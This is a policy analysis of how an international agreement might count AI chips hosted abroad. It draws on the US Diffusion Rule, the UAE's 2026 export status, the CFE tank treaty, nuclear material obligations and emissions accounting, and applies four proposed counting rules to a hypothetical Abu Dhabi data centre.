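Companies based in the United States or a close ally could apply for universal status, which would let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau. Summaries of the rule often mention two limits on how such companies could spread their compute. The official preamble confirms both and adds a third:

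- A company based in the United States could put no more than 50% of its AI computing power outside the country.
- No company with universal status could put more than 25% outside the allied group.
- None could put more than 7% in any single country outside that group.

The percentages applied to all the compute that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned combined. A company that reached the 7% limit in three Gulf or Asian countries would have 4% left for all other countries outside the allied group.

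Companies based in the middle group could apply only for national status, which covered one country at a time. Each approved company would have its own full limit in that country, even if others were approved there too. The limit would rise from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep the companies' clusters about a year behind the size it thought the most advanced models would need.

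Ownership mattered most, because the chips' owner had to apply for approval. If a different company operated them, it needed approval too. At Stargate UAE, both G42 and Oracle would have needed approval if G42 owned the chips and Oracle ran them. Companies with national status would also have had to give the bureau lists of their customers and explain how they could prove the chips had stayed in the approved country. The official text suggests timing replies to nearby secure servers, which is how the delay-based location check works.

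The two kinds of company had their own codes in American export filings, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters. Officials could therefore have separated shipments under those codes from shipments that counted against a country's allocation.

### The same chips bought by G42 or Microsoft

The Bureau of Industry and Security's public guidance, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives the example of a company called ABC. ABC's licensed chips count against the host country's allocation unless ABC has validated status, in which case they count against ABC's own limit.

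The table applies this to a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi in late 2026, when the limit for a company with national status would have been about 270,000.

| Buyer | Whose limit the chips use up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G42 without approval | The UAE's | Twice the standard limit, or all of the doubled one |
| G42 with national status | G42's own in the UAE | 37% of its limit |
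| Microsoft without approval | The UAE's | Same as for G42 without approval |
| Microsoft with universal status | Microsoft's own 7% limit | Allowed if it owns at least 1.43 million worldwide |

This gave the UAE a strong reason to prefer American buyers. If Microsoft bought the cluster, the UAE would gain the data centre and still have its whole allocation for companies without approval, even if Microsoft rented the chips to Emirati customers. G42 had an equally strong reason to seek approval. Hughes Hubbard & Reed told clients that companies based in the middle group would be at a significant disadvantage without it.

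The percentages also encouraged American companies to build at home. A company at the 7% limit needed about 13 chips elsewhere for each one in Abu Dhabi, and at least half of its total had to be in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this as a way for trusted companies to expand abroad while "keeping frontier training at home".

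No company could have owned all of Stargate UAE under the 7% limit. The full gigawatt is 2.02 million H100-equivalents, so the owner would have needed about 29 million worldwide, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The five largest American owners together had about 14 million then, so they could have owned about 1 million in the UAE. They would probably own enough by 2028 to share the site, but G42 couldn't own it alone under either kind of limit.

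### What remained after the rescission

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. The country counts were therefore never tested in practice. The bureau's page for tracking them was last updated on 15 January, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

"Rescinded" is also slightly too strong, because the bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations fourteen months later. The bureau was enforcing it only for certain countries and for companies whose headquarters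 or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country or Macau. For those companies, the requirement applies everywhere outside the United States and is older than the Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

The administration then replaced equal country allocations with separate arrangements for the Gulf. The table's last column compares each arrangement with the old country allocation of about 50,000 H100s over three years, counting each newer chip as 2.5 H100s.

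| Date | Recipient | Amount | Best available source | Compared with the old allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The UAE, with a fifth for G42 | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Press and research reports | 25 times as much, every year |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Microsoft's president | 38% |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Press reports | 175% |
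| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Press reports | 175% |
| July 2026 | Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | No limit stated | Official rule | No fixed amount to compare |

The figure of 500,000 is the least certain. The official rule of July 2026 confirms that the two governments made a technology deal in May 2025, but gives no number of chips. Reports also differ on whether G42 would buy its fifth of the chips or operate it, which could matter a great deal to an agreement that counted chips by owner or operator.

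ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report, gives the November figure for G42, and Bloomberg reported the one for Humain. Each company's approval alone would have exceeded its country's old allocation, but would have been just within the limit of about 100,000 H100s that a company with national status would have had at the end of 2025.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

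On 10 July 2026 the bureau moved the UAE into the group of countries with the easiest access to controlled American goods. The rule sets conditions on that access, although some press reports described chips and military goods as licence-free for the UAE (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, 2026).

Advanced chips going to the UAE still require a licence unless the company receiving them and all their "end users" are on the list of approved recipients. It is unclear whether "end users" include companies that only rent computing time. If they do, a G42 cluster could lose its exemption by taking on an unlisted tenant. The bureau also keeps its separate restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted users, even for approved companies.

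Under the rule, an approved company can import any number of chips. Officials lose a useful count, because a licence would have recorded the quantity before the chips left. They still have the export filings, but no longer have a limit at which they must stop further exports.

MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list. The bureau says only that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the company. Other companies can ask to be added to the list, and the Commerce Secretary should decide within 30 days after consulting the State Department and the president's national security adviser.

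Two parts of the document differ on how G42 and Core42 can keep their approval after 6 April 2027. The explanatory section says that they must apply again if they don't "become U.S. companies" by that date. The text that changes the regulations doesn't mention this condition and says that their approval expires automatically on that date unless the bureau gives notice. G42 might therefore need the bureau to act before the deadline even if it becomes a U.S. company.

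It is also unclear what becoming American would involve. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control experts say they had never seen such a condition. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American company. It could also put its most sensitive business in a separate unit under American control. According to people familiar with the discussions cited in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, Emirati officials have indicated a plan for mostly American ownership. G42 has said only that it already has substantial American ties and keeps its options under review.

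Under an owner rule, the count would again depend on how the owner's nationality was determined. If G42 created a separate unit, perhaps only that unit's chips would count as American. EnterpriseAM points out that the UAE would have to weigh chip access against keeping a national champion. Under national allowances, the UAE would also have to consider how many chips would no longer count toward its total.

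No other state in the Middle East, including Saudi Arabia and Israel, has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The Saudi company Humain presumably still needs licences for its large orders, so the US government should have a better record of Humain's purchases than of G42's future ones.

### How far an agreement could copy the American system

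The Diffusion Rule shows that officials could write a detailed system for counting chips by country without settling every question about ownership. They counted by host country by default and asked for the owner's and operator's records only when a company wanted its own limit. An agreement could do the same. It could also adopt the rule's 7% limit on the share of a company's compute that may be in any one country, which would make it harder for American companies to use up other states' allowances. But the limit would need to be a fixed number of chips, because a percentage would allow a company more chips in each country as its total compute grew.

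The exemptions would be much harder to copy. Chips that Microsoft bought for Abu Dhabi under universal status would have counted towards no country's total, because they would have been outside the UAE's allocation and the United States had set itself none. The bureau could accept that because it wanted to keep advanced chips away from China and had already checked Microsoft. China would have no reason to accept it in an agreement meant to limit both China and the United States.

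The bureau also counted only chips subject to American export law. Those include nearly all the advanced chips Gulf companies buy today, but a Chinese chip made without American technology could have been installed in the same data centre without counting against the UAE's allocation. A treaty would need to count both kinds, and China would have to report its chip exports.

An allowance agreed among rivals would also have to be more stable. In eighteen months, American policy on the UAE went from allowing about 50,000 H100s over three years to allowing a reported 500,000 newer chips a year, and then to unlimited purchases by approved companies. The official rule of July 2026 cites the UAE's support for American interests during the war with Iran as one reason for the last change. A supplier can reward an ally this way whenever it likes, but the parties to a treaty would expect a say before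 one state's allowance grew.

Enforcement is the other large difference. If a Gulf company broke the Diffusion Rule, the bureau could refuse its next licence, and the company would struggle to find equally good chips elsewhere. A treaty body would have no chips to withhold, so it would need the United States to stop supplying a state that exceeded its allowance. If the United States exceeded its own allowance, it would be unlikely to cut off its own supply.

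## How have other agreements counted things held abroad, and could the rules be combined?

The United States could write its own rule for counting chips, and change it a few months later, because it controlled the supply. Governments that needed each other's consent have had to negotiate their rules for counting tanks, uranium and greenhouse gases. None of these is quite like a rented chip, but the agreements contain most of the parts that a combined rule for compute would need.

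### Tanks in Europe

In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, with similar limits on armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. The members of each alliance then divided its total among themselves.

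Every tank in the area counted unless it met one of seven exceptions, such as being in a historical collection or awaiting export. Governments declared what their own forces held there. The United States has no territory in Europe, but it declared 5,904 tanks, according to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website. An American tank in Bavaria therefore counted as American, though counting it as German would have made little difference, because NATO's total would have included it either way.

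It mattered more once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and some of its former members were joining NATO. In November 1999 the 30 parties signed an adapted treaty with two kinds of limit. A national ceiling capped the equipment a state owned in the area. A territorial ceiling capped the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on its soil, including other countries'. The table gives some of the tank ceilings from the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999). (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.)

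| State | National ceiling | Territorial ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 |
| Netherlands | 520 | 809 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 |
| Russia | 6,350 | 6,350 |
| United States | 1,812 | None, as it has no territory in the area |

An American tank in Germany would have counted against the American national ceiling and the German territorial one. The two ceilings limit different things and neither total includes the tank twice, so this isn't double counting. Germany could have owned as many tanks as its national ceiling allowed and still hosted 1,260 foreign ones. Luxembourg, which could have hosted 143 tanks but owned none, is the closest match to a Gulf state with a large American data centre.

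Two smaller provisions would also be useful for chips. Foreign equipment needed the host country's explicit consent in advance, unless the UN Security Council had authorised it. Equipment in transit didn't count against the countries it crossed if it spent no more than 21 days in any one of them and 42 days in all. A similar time limit for chips would make it harder for companies to avoid a count by holding them in a foreign warehouse over the counting date.

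Some states also had a lower limit for equipment in active units and had to keep the rest at declared storage sites. They could raise the active limit, but had to lower their national ceiling by four tanks for each tank they added. Belarus could have activated 50 more tanks by lowering its ceiling by 200. An AI agreement could treat idle chips in the same way.

A state could raise its national ceiling only if another state lowered its own. Without every state's consent, it could raise the ceiling over five years by 20% or 40 tanks, whichever was greater, but by no more than 150 tanks. A 20% limit would let the UAE raise its hypothetical allowance from 1 million to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, still far too little to cover the 2.02 million in Abu Dhabi.

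### How the tank count was disputed

The parties exchanged detailed data every year and inspected each other's sites. The Arms Control Association counts about 6,000 inspections through 2008, but it also gives an undated total of more than 4,000.

The first dispute began before the leaders signed. The Soviet Union had moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where no limits applied, and its inspectable sites had fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. American officials suspected it had failed to declare 20,000 to 40,000 items of equipment. By January 1991 they had cut the estimate to 2,000 to 3,000, according to a later part of the Federation of American Scientists history.

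The Soviet army had also transferred three divisions to the naval infantry and equipped new coastal defence units with 813 tanks. Soviet diplomats argued that naval forces were outside the treaty, so the equipment didn't count. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Pentagon officials mostly regarded this as "plain old chiseling". The transfers to exempt forces came to 6,289 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and several countries suspended ratification over them.

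In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the transferred equipment and still stay within the limits. It also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals by the end of 1995. NATO inspectors had no right to visit sites there, so NATO had to rely on satellites.

Companies and governments could likewise ship chips to a state outside the agreement, or reclassify a cluster as military or scientific if the agreement exempted either. The negotiators of the CFE Treaty had foreseen some misuse of exemptions. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* explains, a state had to prove that an exception applied, and the number of exempt items had to fit its normal practice. For example, a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research could not suddenly claim an exemption for 500.

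The adapted treaty never came into force. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, according to Graef in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified it, and Ukraine never completed the formalities. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and left on 7 November 2023. That same day, the United States and its NATO allies announced that they would suspend it too, according to Giveh and Kimball (2023) in *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*.

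By then the original treaty had contributed to the destruction of 50,000 to 70,000 weapons, depending on the estimate. There is therefore long experience with limits for each alliance, but none with the paired ceilings. The treaty's end had much more to do with Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine than with how weapons were counted, but membership was part of the quarrel. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO without being parties to the original treaty, which had no procedure for admitting them, and Russia complained that they had no limits at all. A host country outside an AI agreement would cause the same complaint, so negotiators should let new states join from the first day.

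Tanks differ from compute mainly because an army normally uses its own tanks, while compute is often rented. The territorial ceilings left out aircraft and helicopters. The 1990 treaty had no regional limits on them either, because they move too easily for inspectors to check such limits. Chips resemble tanks in this respect, but workloads are more like aircraft, since OpenAI could move a job from Abu Dhabi to Texas without moving any hardware.

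### Uranium with several labels

Countries that export uranium often attach conditions, for example that the buyer use it only for peaceful purposes and ask before passing it on. Nuclear officials call material under such conditions "obligated". The obligation is recorded in the accounts and stays with the material when it crosses a border.

A US government notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes a shipment of 186 spent fuel assemblies from a research reactor in Sydney to a reprocessing plant in France. The assemblies contained about 425 kilograms of US-obligated uranium and 4 kilograms of US-obligated plutonium. The plutonium had formed inside the Australian reactor, so the US obligation extended to material that did not exist when the uranium was supplied.

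One batch of uranium can carry several labels. If an American plant enriches uranium from an Australian mine, both countries can attach conditions to it. Uranium from different suppliers also gets mixed during processing. Nobody can then tell which atoms came from where, so accountants assign each supplier's label to a share of the mixture.

Companies can also exchange labels without moving the uranium. The World Nuclear Association (2015) describes swaps of ownership, location and obligations, which it says companies use partly to keep fuel from coming under several countries' agreements at once. For example, a utility that held Australian-labelled uranium in Germany and Canadian-labelled uranium in France could swap the two labels.

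In the European Union, the European Commission keeps these accounts. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) covers suppliers' obligations and exchanges of those obligations in separate articles, and operators must request authorisation for an exchange on a special form. According to a 2024 draft from the Council of the EU, the Commission must also send supplier countries notices of transfers and yearly inventories.

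A company could use a swap to move the strictest label to wherever it causes the least trouble. Every supplier's total would stay the same, but a site that a supplier had wanted to watch might no longer hold any material carrying that supplier's label. Requiring authorisation lets an official refuse such a swap.

Labels would be easier to attach to chips than to uranium, because each chip has its own serial number and doesn't mix with others. But chips are more like equipment than nuclear material, and equipment seems to be harder to include for political or administrative reasons. The same 2024 draft would have covered items other than nuclear material, but a later draft from the Council of the EU left them out.

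The bigger difference is that an obligation sets conditions and doesn't use up an allowance. Three suppliers can have rights over the same kilogram without conflict, but if three states each had the same chip counted against their allowances, the world total would include it three times.

Labels offer a way to deal with hosts outside an agreement. A supplier can require its consent before anyone passes the material to another country, and can refuse if that country has accepted no safeguards. An AI agreement could attach the same condition to chips, so that a Gulf company would need permission to resell them to a state that had not joined. This would work only if the chip-making countries were parties to the agreement.

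### National greenhouse-gas totals

Climate negotiators have faced a problem very similar to that of counting compute abroad, because people in one country consume things whose production causes emissions in another. They chose to count mainly by territory. Under the *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, from the UN's climate science panel, a country reports the gases released on its territory and in offshore areas under its jurisdiction, regardless of who owns the factory or buys the product.

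This rule already applies to data centres. If a gas-fired power station in Abu Dhabi supplies Stargate UAE, its emissions belong in the Emirati inventory, even if OpenAI uses every chip. The rule is easy to apply because governments have tax records and fuel statistics, but no comparable statistics exist for compute.

Road fuel is a small exception because it is counted where drivers buy it, not where they burn it. Low fuel taxes have long attracted foreign drivers to Luxembourg, so its emissions inventory includes fuel they burn at home. Counting at the point of sale is accurate and cheap, but it can give a small country a total that poorly reflects its own population's use. The Gulf states could have the same problem with compute.

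Ships and aircraft on international journeys are a larger exception. Countries report the fuel sold for these journeys but leave the emissions out of their national totals. When a tanker refuels at the Emirati port of Fujairah and sails to Singapore, neither country's total includes the emissions from the journey. Governments have instead pursued limits on these emissions through the UN agencies for shipping and aviation. This avoided an argument over whether to assign the emissions by flag, owner or port. Data centres on ships or satellites could also be left out of every country's total, which would give companies a reason to put more of them there.

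The main alternative is to count by consumption. A country's total then includes the emissions from making its imports and excludes those from making its exports. In *Growth in emission transfers via international trade from 1990 to 2008*, Peters, Minx and colleagues (2011) calculated that net transfers from developing to developed countries grew from 0.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008. Developed countries as a group therefore had lower emissions when counted by territory than when counted by consumption.

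Counting emissions by consumption corresponds to counting compute by user. Under both methods, a country can't lower its total by moving production abroad, but the count depends on what happens in places the country doesn't govern. Researchers usually estimate consumption-based emissions from models of trade between whole industries. These estimates are good enough to show a trend, but not to prove that a state was 3% over its limit. Logs and rental contracts could make counts of compute much more precise, if operators kept them honestly.

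### Trading reductions under the Paris Agreement

Countries in the Paris Agreement can also trade emission reductions. The buyer and the seller could then both claim the same reduction, one because it paid for it and the other because it made it. Article 6 therefore requires them to avoid double counting, which they do through a "corresponding adjustment". The seller adds the traded tonnes to the emissions total it reports against its climate target, and the buyer subtracts the same number from its own.

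Suppose a project cuts a host country's emissions by 10 million tonnes, to 90 million, and the country sells that reduction to a buyer that emits 200 million. The host reports 100 million against its target and the buyer reports 190 million. The reports total 290 million, the same as the two countries' actual emissions.

Expert reviewers check the countries' reports, and governments have to authorise each trade. But two governments' entries can match and still be wrong. Under the older Kyoto Protocol, Russia could sell reductions from projects on its territory if it gave up an equal amount of its own allowance. It had far more allowance than it needed, so it lost little by approving inflated claims. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF₆ abatement projects in Russia*, found that some chemical plants there made more waste gas once they could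 earn credits for destroying it.

The Gulf could have the same problem, because a state with plenty of unused compute allowance would care just as little whether a tenant was really local.

The comparison with climate has an important limit, because who uses the chips may matter as well as how many there are. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a trade that keeps the world total correct does no harm. But a million chips may matter much more to China if OpenAI uses them than if an Emirati hospital does. Countries also choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement and face no penalty for missing them, so they have less reason to cheat than they would under binding limits on compute.

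### A leased data centre in company accounts

Companies that report their own emissions mostly follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of private standards. Its *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2004) lets a company choose between two ways of deciding which emissions are its own. Under the equity share approach, it counts emissions in proportion to its stake in each business. Under the control approach, it counts all the emissions of businesses it controls and none from those it doesn't. Control can be financial (power over a business's financial policies for the company's own gain) or operational (power over how the business runs).

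When a data centre is leased, the choice can determine who counts its electricity. Suppose G42 owned the whole Abu Dhabi site, including the chips, and leased it to OpenAI, which ran it. An operating lease is an ordinary rental, while accountants treat a finance lease as a purchase.

| Approach both companies use | Operating lease | Finance lease |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share or financial control | G42 | OpenAI |
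| Operational control | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The table shows which company would count the emissions from the site's electricity in its main total. The other company could report them in a separate category for emissions elsewhere in its business chain, but the 2004 standard does not require companies to report that category.

If the two companies choose different approaches, the electricity can be left out of both main totals or counted in both. With an operating lease, it would be left out if G42 chose operational control and OpenAI chose financial control, and counted twice if they made the opposite choices. The standard accepts this because its purpose is to describe each company's emissions, not to add them up. It suggests that partners in a joint operation settle responsibility for the emissions by contract. A treaty on compute would have to impose one approach on everyone.

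Companies can also lower their main totals by outsourcing work or restructuring leases, and the standard does not require an outside audit. Its definitions are still useful because thousands of accountants already know how to apply them to leases. But the definitions assign emissions to companies, so a treaty would also need a way to determine each company's nationality.

### Four combined rules

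The four rules below are based on these precedents, but no government has proposed any of them. The example is again the Abu Dhabi site, with 2.02 million H100-equivalents that G42 owns, Oracle operates and OpenAI uses. Unless stated otherwise, the UAE's allowance is 1 million H100-equivalents and the US allowance is 10 million.

| Combined rule | UAE, if OpenAI is the only user | US, if OpenAI is the only user | UAE, with 20% local use | US, with 20% local use |
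|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate host and user ceilings | 2.02 million hosted, 0 used | 0 hosted, 2.02 million used | 2.02 million hosted, 404,000 used | 0 hosted, 1.616 million used |
| Effective control, if Oracle and OpenAI have it | 0 | 2.02 million | 0 | 2.02 million |
| Contracted share | 0 | 2.02 million | 404,000 | 1.616 million |
| Joint declaration, if the states agree to follow use | 0 | 2.02 million | 404,000 | 1.616 million |
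| Joint declaration, if they disagree | 2.02 million | 0 | 2.02 million | 0 |

### Separate ceilings for host and user

Each state would have a host ceiling on the chips on its territory and a user ceiling on the compute its companies and agencies use anywhere. This adapts the paired ceilings for tanks, but the second ceiling applies to users instead of owners. Suppose the UAE's host ceiling were 2.5 million and its user ceiling 1 million, and both American ceilings were 10 million. The site would take up 81% of the UAE's host ceiling and 20% of the American user ceiling, or 16% if local customers used some of the compute.

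The result depends on how far above the national ceiling negotiators set the territorial one. Germany's territorial ceiling for tanks was 37% above its national ceiling. At the same ratio, the UAE could host 1.37 million H100-equivalents and would have to remove about 650,000. If negotiators followed Luxembourg's example, the territorial ceiling could be large even if the host country's own use were tiny.

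Separate ceilings would close the biggest loophole in the host rule. If American companies already used 10 million H100-equivalents at home, they could not use any in Abu Dhabi, even if the UAE were below its own ceiling. The user ceiling would apply even if the UAE stayed outside the agreement, although inspectors might then have to rely on the American companies' records alone.

The verifier would need the chip register for the host ceiling and the tenants' contracts and logs for the user ceiling. That is nearly twice the work, but each set of records could be used to check the other. If the UAE declared 2.02 million chips on the site and users' home governments declared 1.5 million in use, the operator would have to show that the remaining 520,000 were idle.

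Idle chips would also be the easiest way to exploit the rule. An American company could keep idle chips in Abu Dhabi, where they would count only against the UAE's host ceiling, and switch them on in a crisis. To prevent this, the agreement could count idle chips against the operator's home state under the user ceiling, or adopt a version of the four-for-one exchange for stored tanks.

The rule would also leave hosts with unused room under their user ceilings. In the example with OpenAI alone, the UAE has 1 million H100-equivalents of unused room. An Emirati company could in effect rent out that room by acting as the official tenant for an American developer, so inspectors would have to look beyond the name on the lease, as under the ordinary user rule. Governments would also have to negotiate two numbers for every state, and a state that did badly on one would probably want to be compensated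 in the other.

### One ceiling for effective control

Under this rule, each state would have a single ceiling, and a cluster would count in full against the state whose companies or agencies effectively controlled it. This resembles the control approach in company emissions accounts. The treaty could define control by four powers, which are to accept or refuse customers, to decide which jobs run, to lock other companies out of the machines, and to sell or remove the chips. If a state's companies held at least three of these powers, the whole cluster would count against that state.

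At the Abu Dhabi site, Oracle would probably hold the powers over customers and access, OpenAI would decide which jobs ran, and G42 could sell the chips. The United States would therefore hold three of the four powers, so 2.02 million would count against its allowance, or 20% of the total, and nothing would count against the UAE's. Local customers would not change this unless they had machines of their own that Oracle couldn't lock them out of.

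The result depends heavily on which powers are on the list, and the list leaves out the power to shut off the electricity. If negotiators decided that this power outweighed the others, all 2.02 million would count against the UAE, twice its allowance. They could defend either choice. Counting compute against whoever can stop a dangerous training run fits the aim of preventing one, while counting it against whoever chooses the jobs fits the aim of limiting what each country's companies can build.

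The verifier would need the same contracts and access records as under the owner and operator rules. It could also run a drill in which each company tried to stop a harmless test job without the others' help. The drill would be better evidence than a contract, though a company might pretend to be less capable than it was.

Counting the entire cluster against one state would make small changes in a contract very valuable. If G42 gained the right to refuse customers, each country would hold two powers and neither would have three. Companies could deliberately divide the powers so that a large cluster had no controller. The treaty could count the cluster against the host in that case, but then American companies short of allowance would have a reason to give G42 one more power on paper.

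Dormant rights would also cause trouble. OpenAI might normally have no power over access but have the right to take over from Oracle in an emergency that OpenAI itself could declare. Inspectors could count that right as existing control, just as a treaty might count a one-dollar purchase option as ownership under the owner rule. But they would first have to find it, which could be hard because companies sometimes put sensitive terms in side letters.

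### A split by contracted share

This rule would count against each state the share of the site's capacity that its companies and agencies had a contractual right to use. It borrows the proportional method used in equity-share accounting and for mixed uranium, but applies it to capacity instead of shareholdings or atoms. Unsold capacity would count against the owner's state.

If OpenAI had contracts for 70% of the site, Emirati customers had contracts for 20% and the last 10% were unsold, 1.414 million H100-equivalents would count toward the United States' limit. Another 606,000 would count toward the UAE's, with 404,000 for local customers and 202,000 for the unsold capacity, which G42 owned. Both countries would be within their limits, and the two counts would add up to the site's full 2.02 million.

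A contract usually lasts longer than a job, so the totals would change less than under the pure user rule. The verifier could collect the contracts and check that the shares added up to 100%, instead of metering every job. It would also need amendments and subleases, so that the compute was attributed to the final tenant.

Some cloud contracts promise a certain amount of computing without naming the machines, and an operator may sell more capacity than it has because customers rarely need everything at once. If customers held contracts for 130% of a site's capacity, the verifier could scale each share down by the same factor to bring the total to 100%. But a customer with a guaranteed right to its machines might object to being treated like one without that guarantee.

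The rule's particular weakness is that a customer may contract for capacity it never uses. Suppose an Emirati ministry reserved 49% of the site and let OpenAI run jobs on its idle machines for a token fee. The rule would count 989,800 H100-equivalents against the UAE, just below its limit, and 1.03 million against the United States, although OpenAI was using the whole site. The arrangement would free up nearly a million H100-equivalents of the American allowance.

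Inspectors could compare the contracts with the logs for a sample of days. If the two differed by more than, say, 10%, the agreement could count either a state's contracted share or its actual use against it, whichever was higher. In the ministry's case, 2.02 million would then count against the United States and 989,800 would still count against the UAE. Together these would exceed the site's total. That would be unfair as a measurement, but it would be a useful penalty because it would remove the benefit of the false contract. The verifier would need access to the logs to apply this rule, so the agreement could reduce metering but would still need some.

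### A joint declaration

The remaining rule would let the states involved decide how to divide a site's compute between them. The host and the home states of the owner, operator and main users would file one declaration of their shares, which would have to add up to 100%. If they could not agree by a deadline, all of the compute would count as the host's.

The accounting could work like the corresponding adjustments under the Paris Agreement. The UAE would first count all 2.02 million H100-equivalents. If the two governments agreed to assign compute by who uses it, and local customers accounted for 20% of use, the UAE would subtract 1.616 million and the United States would add the same amount. The adjustment would take effect only once both governments had reported it and their figures matched, so that none of the site's compute could be left out of both national totals.

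The default would put the UAE in a weak bargaining position. If the two countries disagreed, the UAE would be at 202% of its allowance and the United States would lose nothing, so American negotiators could refuse every division or demand something in return for accepting one. To stay within its allowance, the UAE would need the United States to accept at least 1.02 million.

The UAE's best defence would be to negotiate early. It could refuse to admit the chips or connect the power until the United States had signed a declaration dividing the site's compute between them, much as the adapted CFE Treaty required a host state's consent before foreign tanks arrived. If the declaration expired every year, the United States could wait until the site was running and then decline to renew, leaving all the compute counted against the UAE. The agreement could prevent this by keeping the old division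 in force until the governments agreed on a new one, and using the host default only for new sites.

A different default might produce fairer negotiations. If both states were charged in full while they disagreed, the UAE would be at 202% and the United States would lose 20% of its allowance. Both would then have a reason to settle, although the UAE would be under more pressure because only it would be over its limit.

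The verifier would have fairly little to do when everyone agreed. It would count the chips on the site, confirm that the right states had signed, and check that their entries matched. To know which states had to sign, it would need the names and nationalities of the owner, operator and main users. The agreement would also need a threshold, perhaps 5% of the site's capacity, so that a small user's state could not claim a veto. Compute used by anyone below the threshold would count against the operator's state.

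Friendly governments could also agree on a division regardless of who used the compute. The United States and the UAE might assign 1 million H100-equivalents to the UAE and 1.02 million to the United States while OpenAI used the whole site. The world total would be correct, but the United States would in effect be using the UAE's entire allowance. China would probably regard this as the host rule's loophole, formalised by agreement.

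The agreement could let any party challenge a declaration before a joint body, as the CFE Treaty did for disputes over its counts. It could also cap the amount a state takes on for a foreign user at, say, 20% of its allowance. For the UAE that would be 200,000, so the United States would have to accept at least 1.82 million of the site's total if OpenAI were the only user. Enforcing the cap would require evidence of who used the chips, which would make the declaration less simple.

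States outside the agreement would need separate treatment. If a user's home state had not joined, it could not sign for its share of the compute, which would stay with the host. This would give the UAE a good reason to turn such users away. If the host had not joined, the compute that would normally be counted against it could be counted against the operator's state instead, or against the user's state if the operator's had not joined either. If none of the three had joined, the parties' remaining remedy would be the one nuclear suppliers use, withholding consent before the chips leave.
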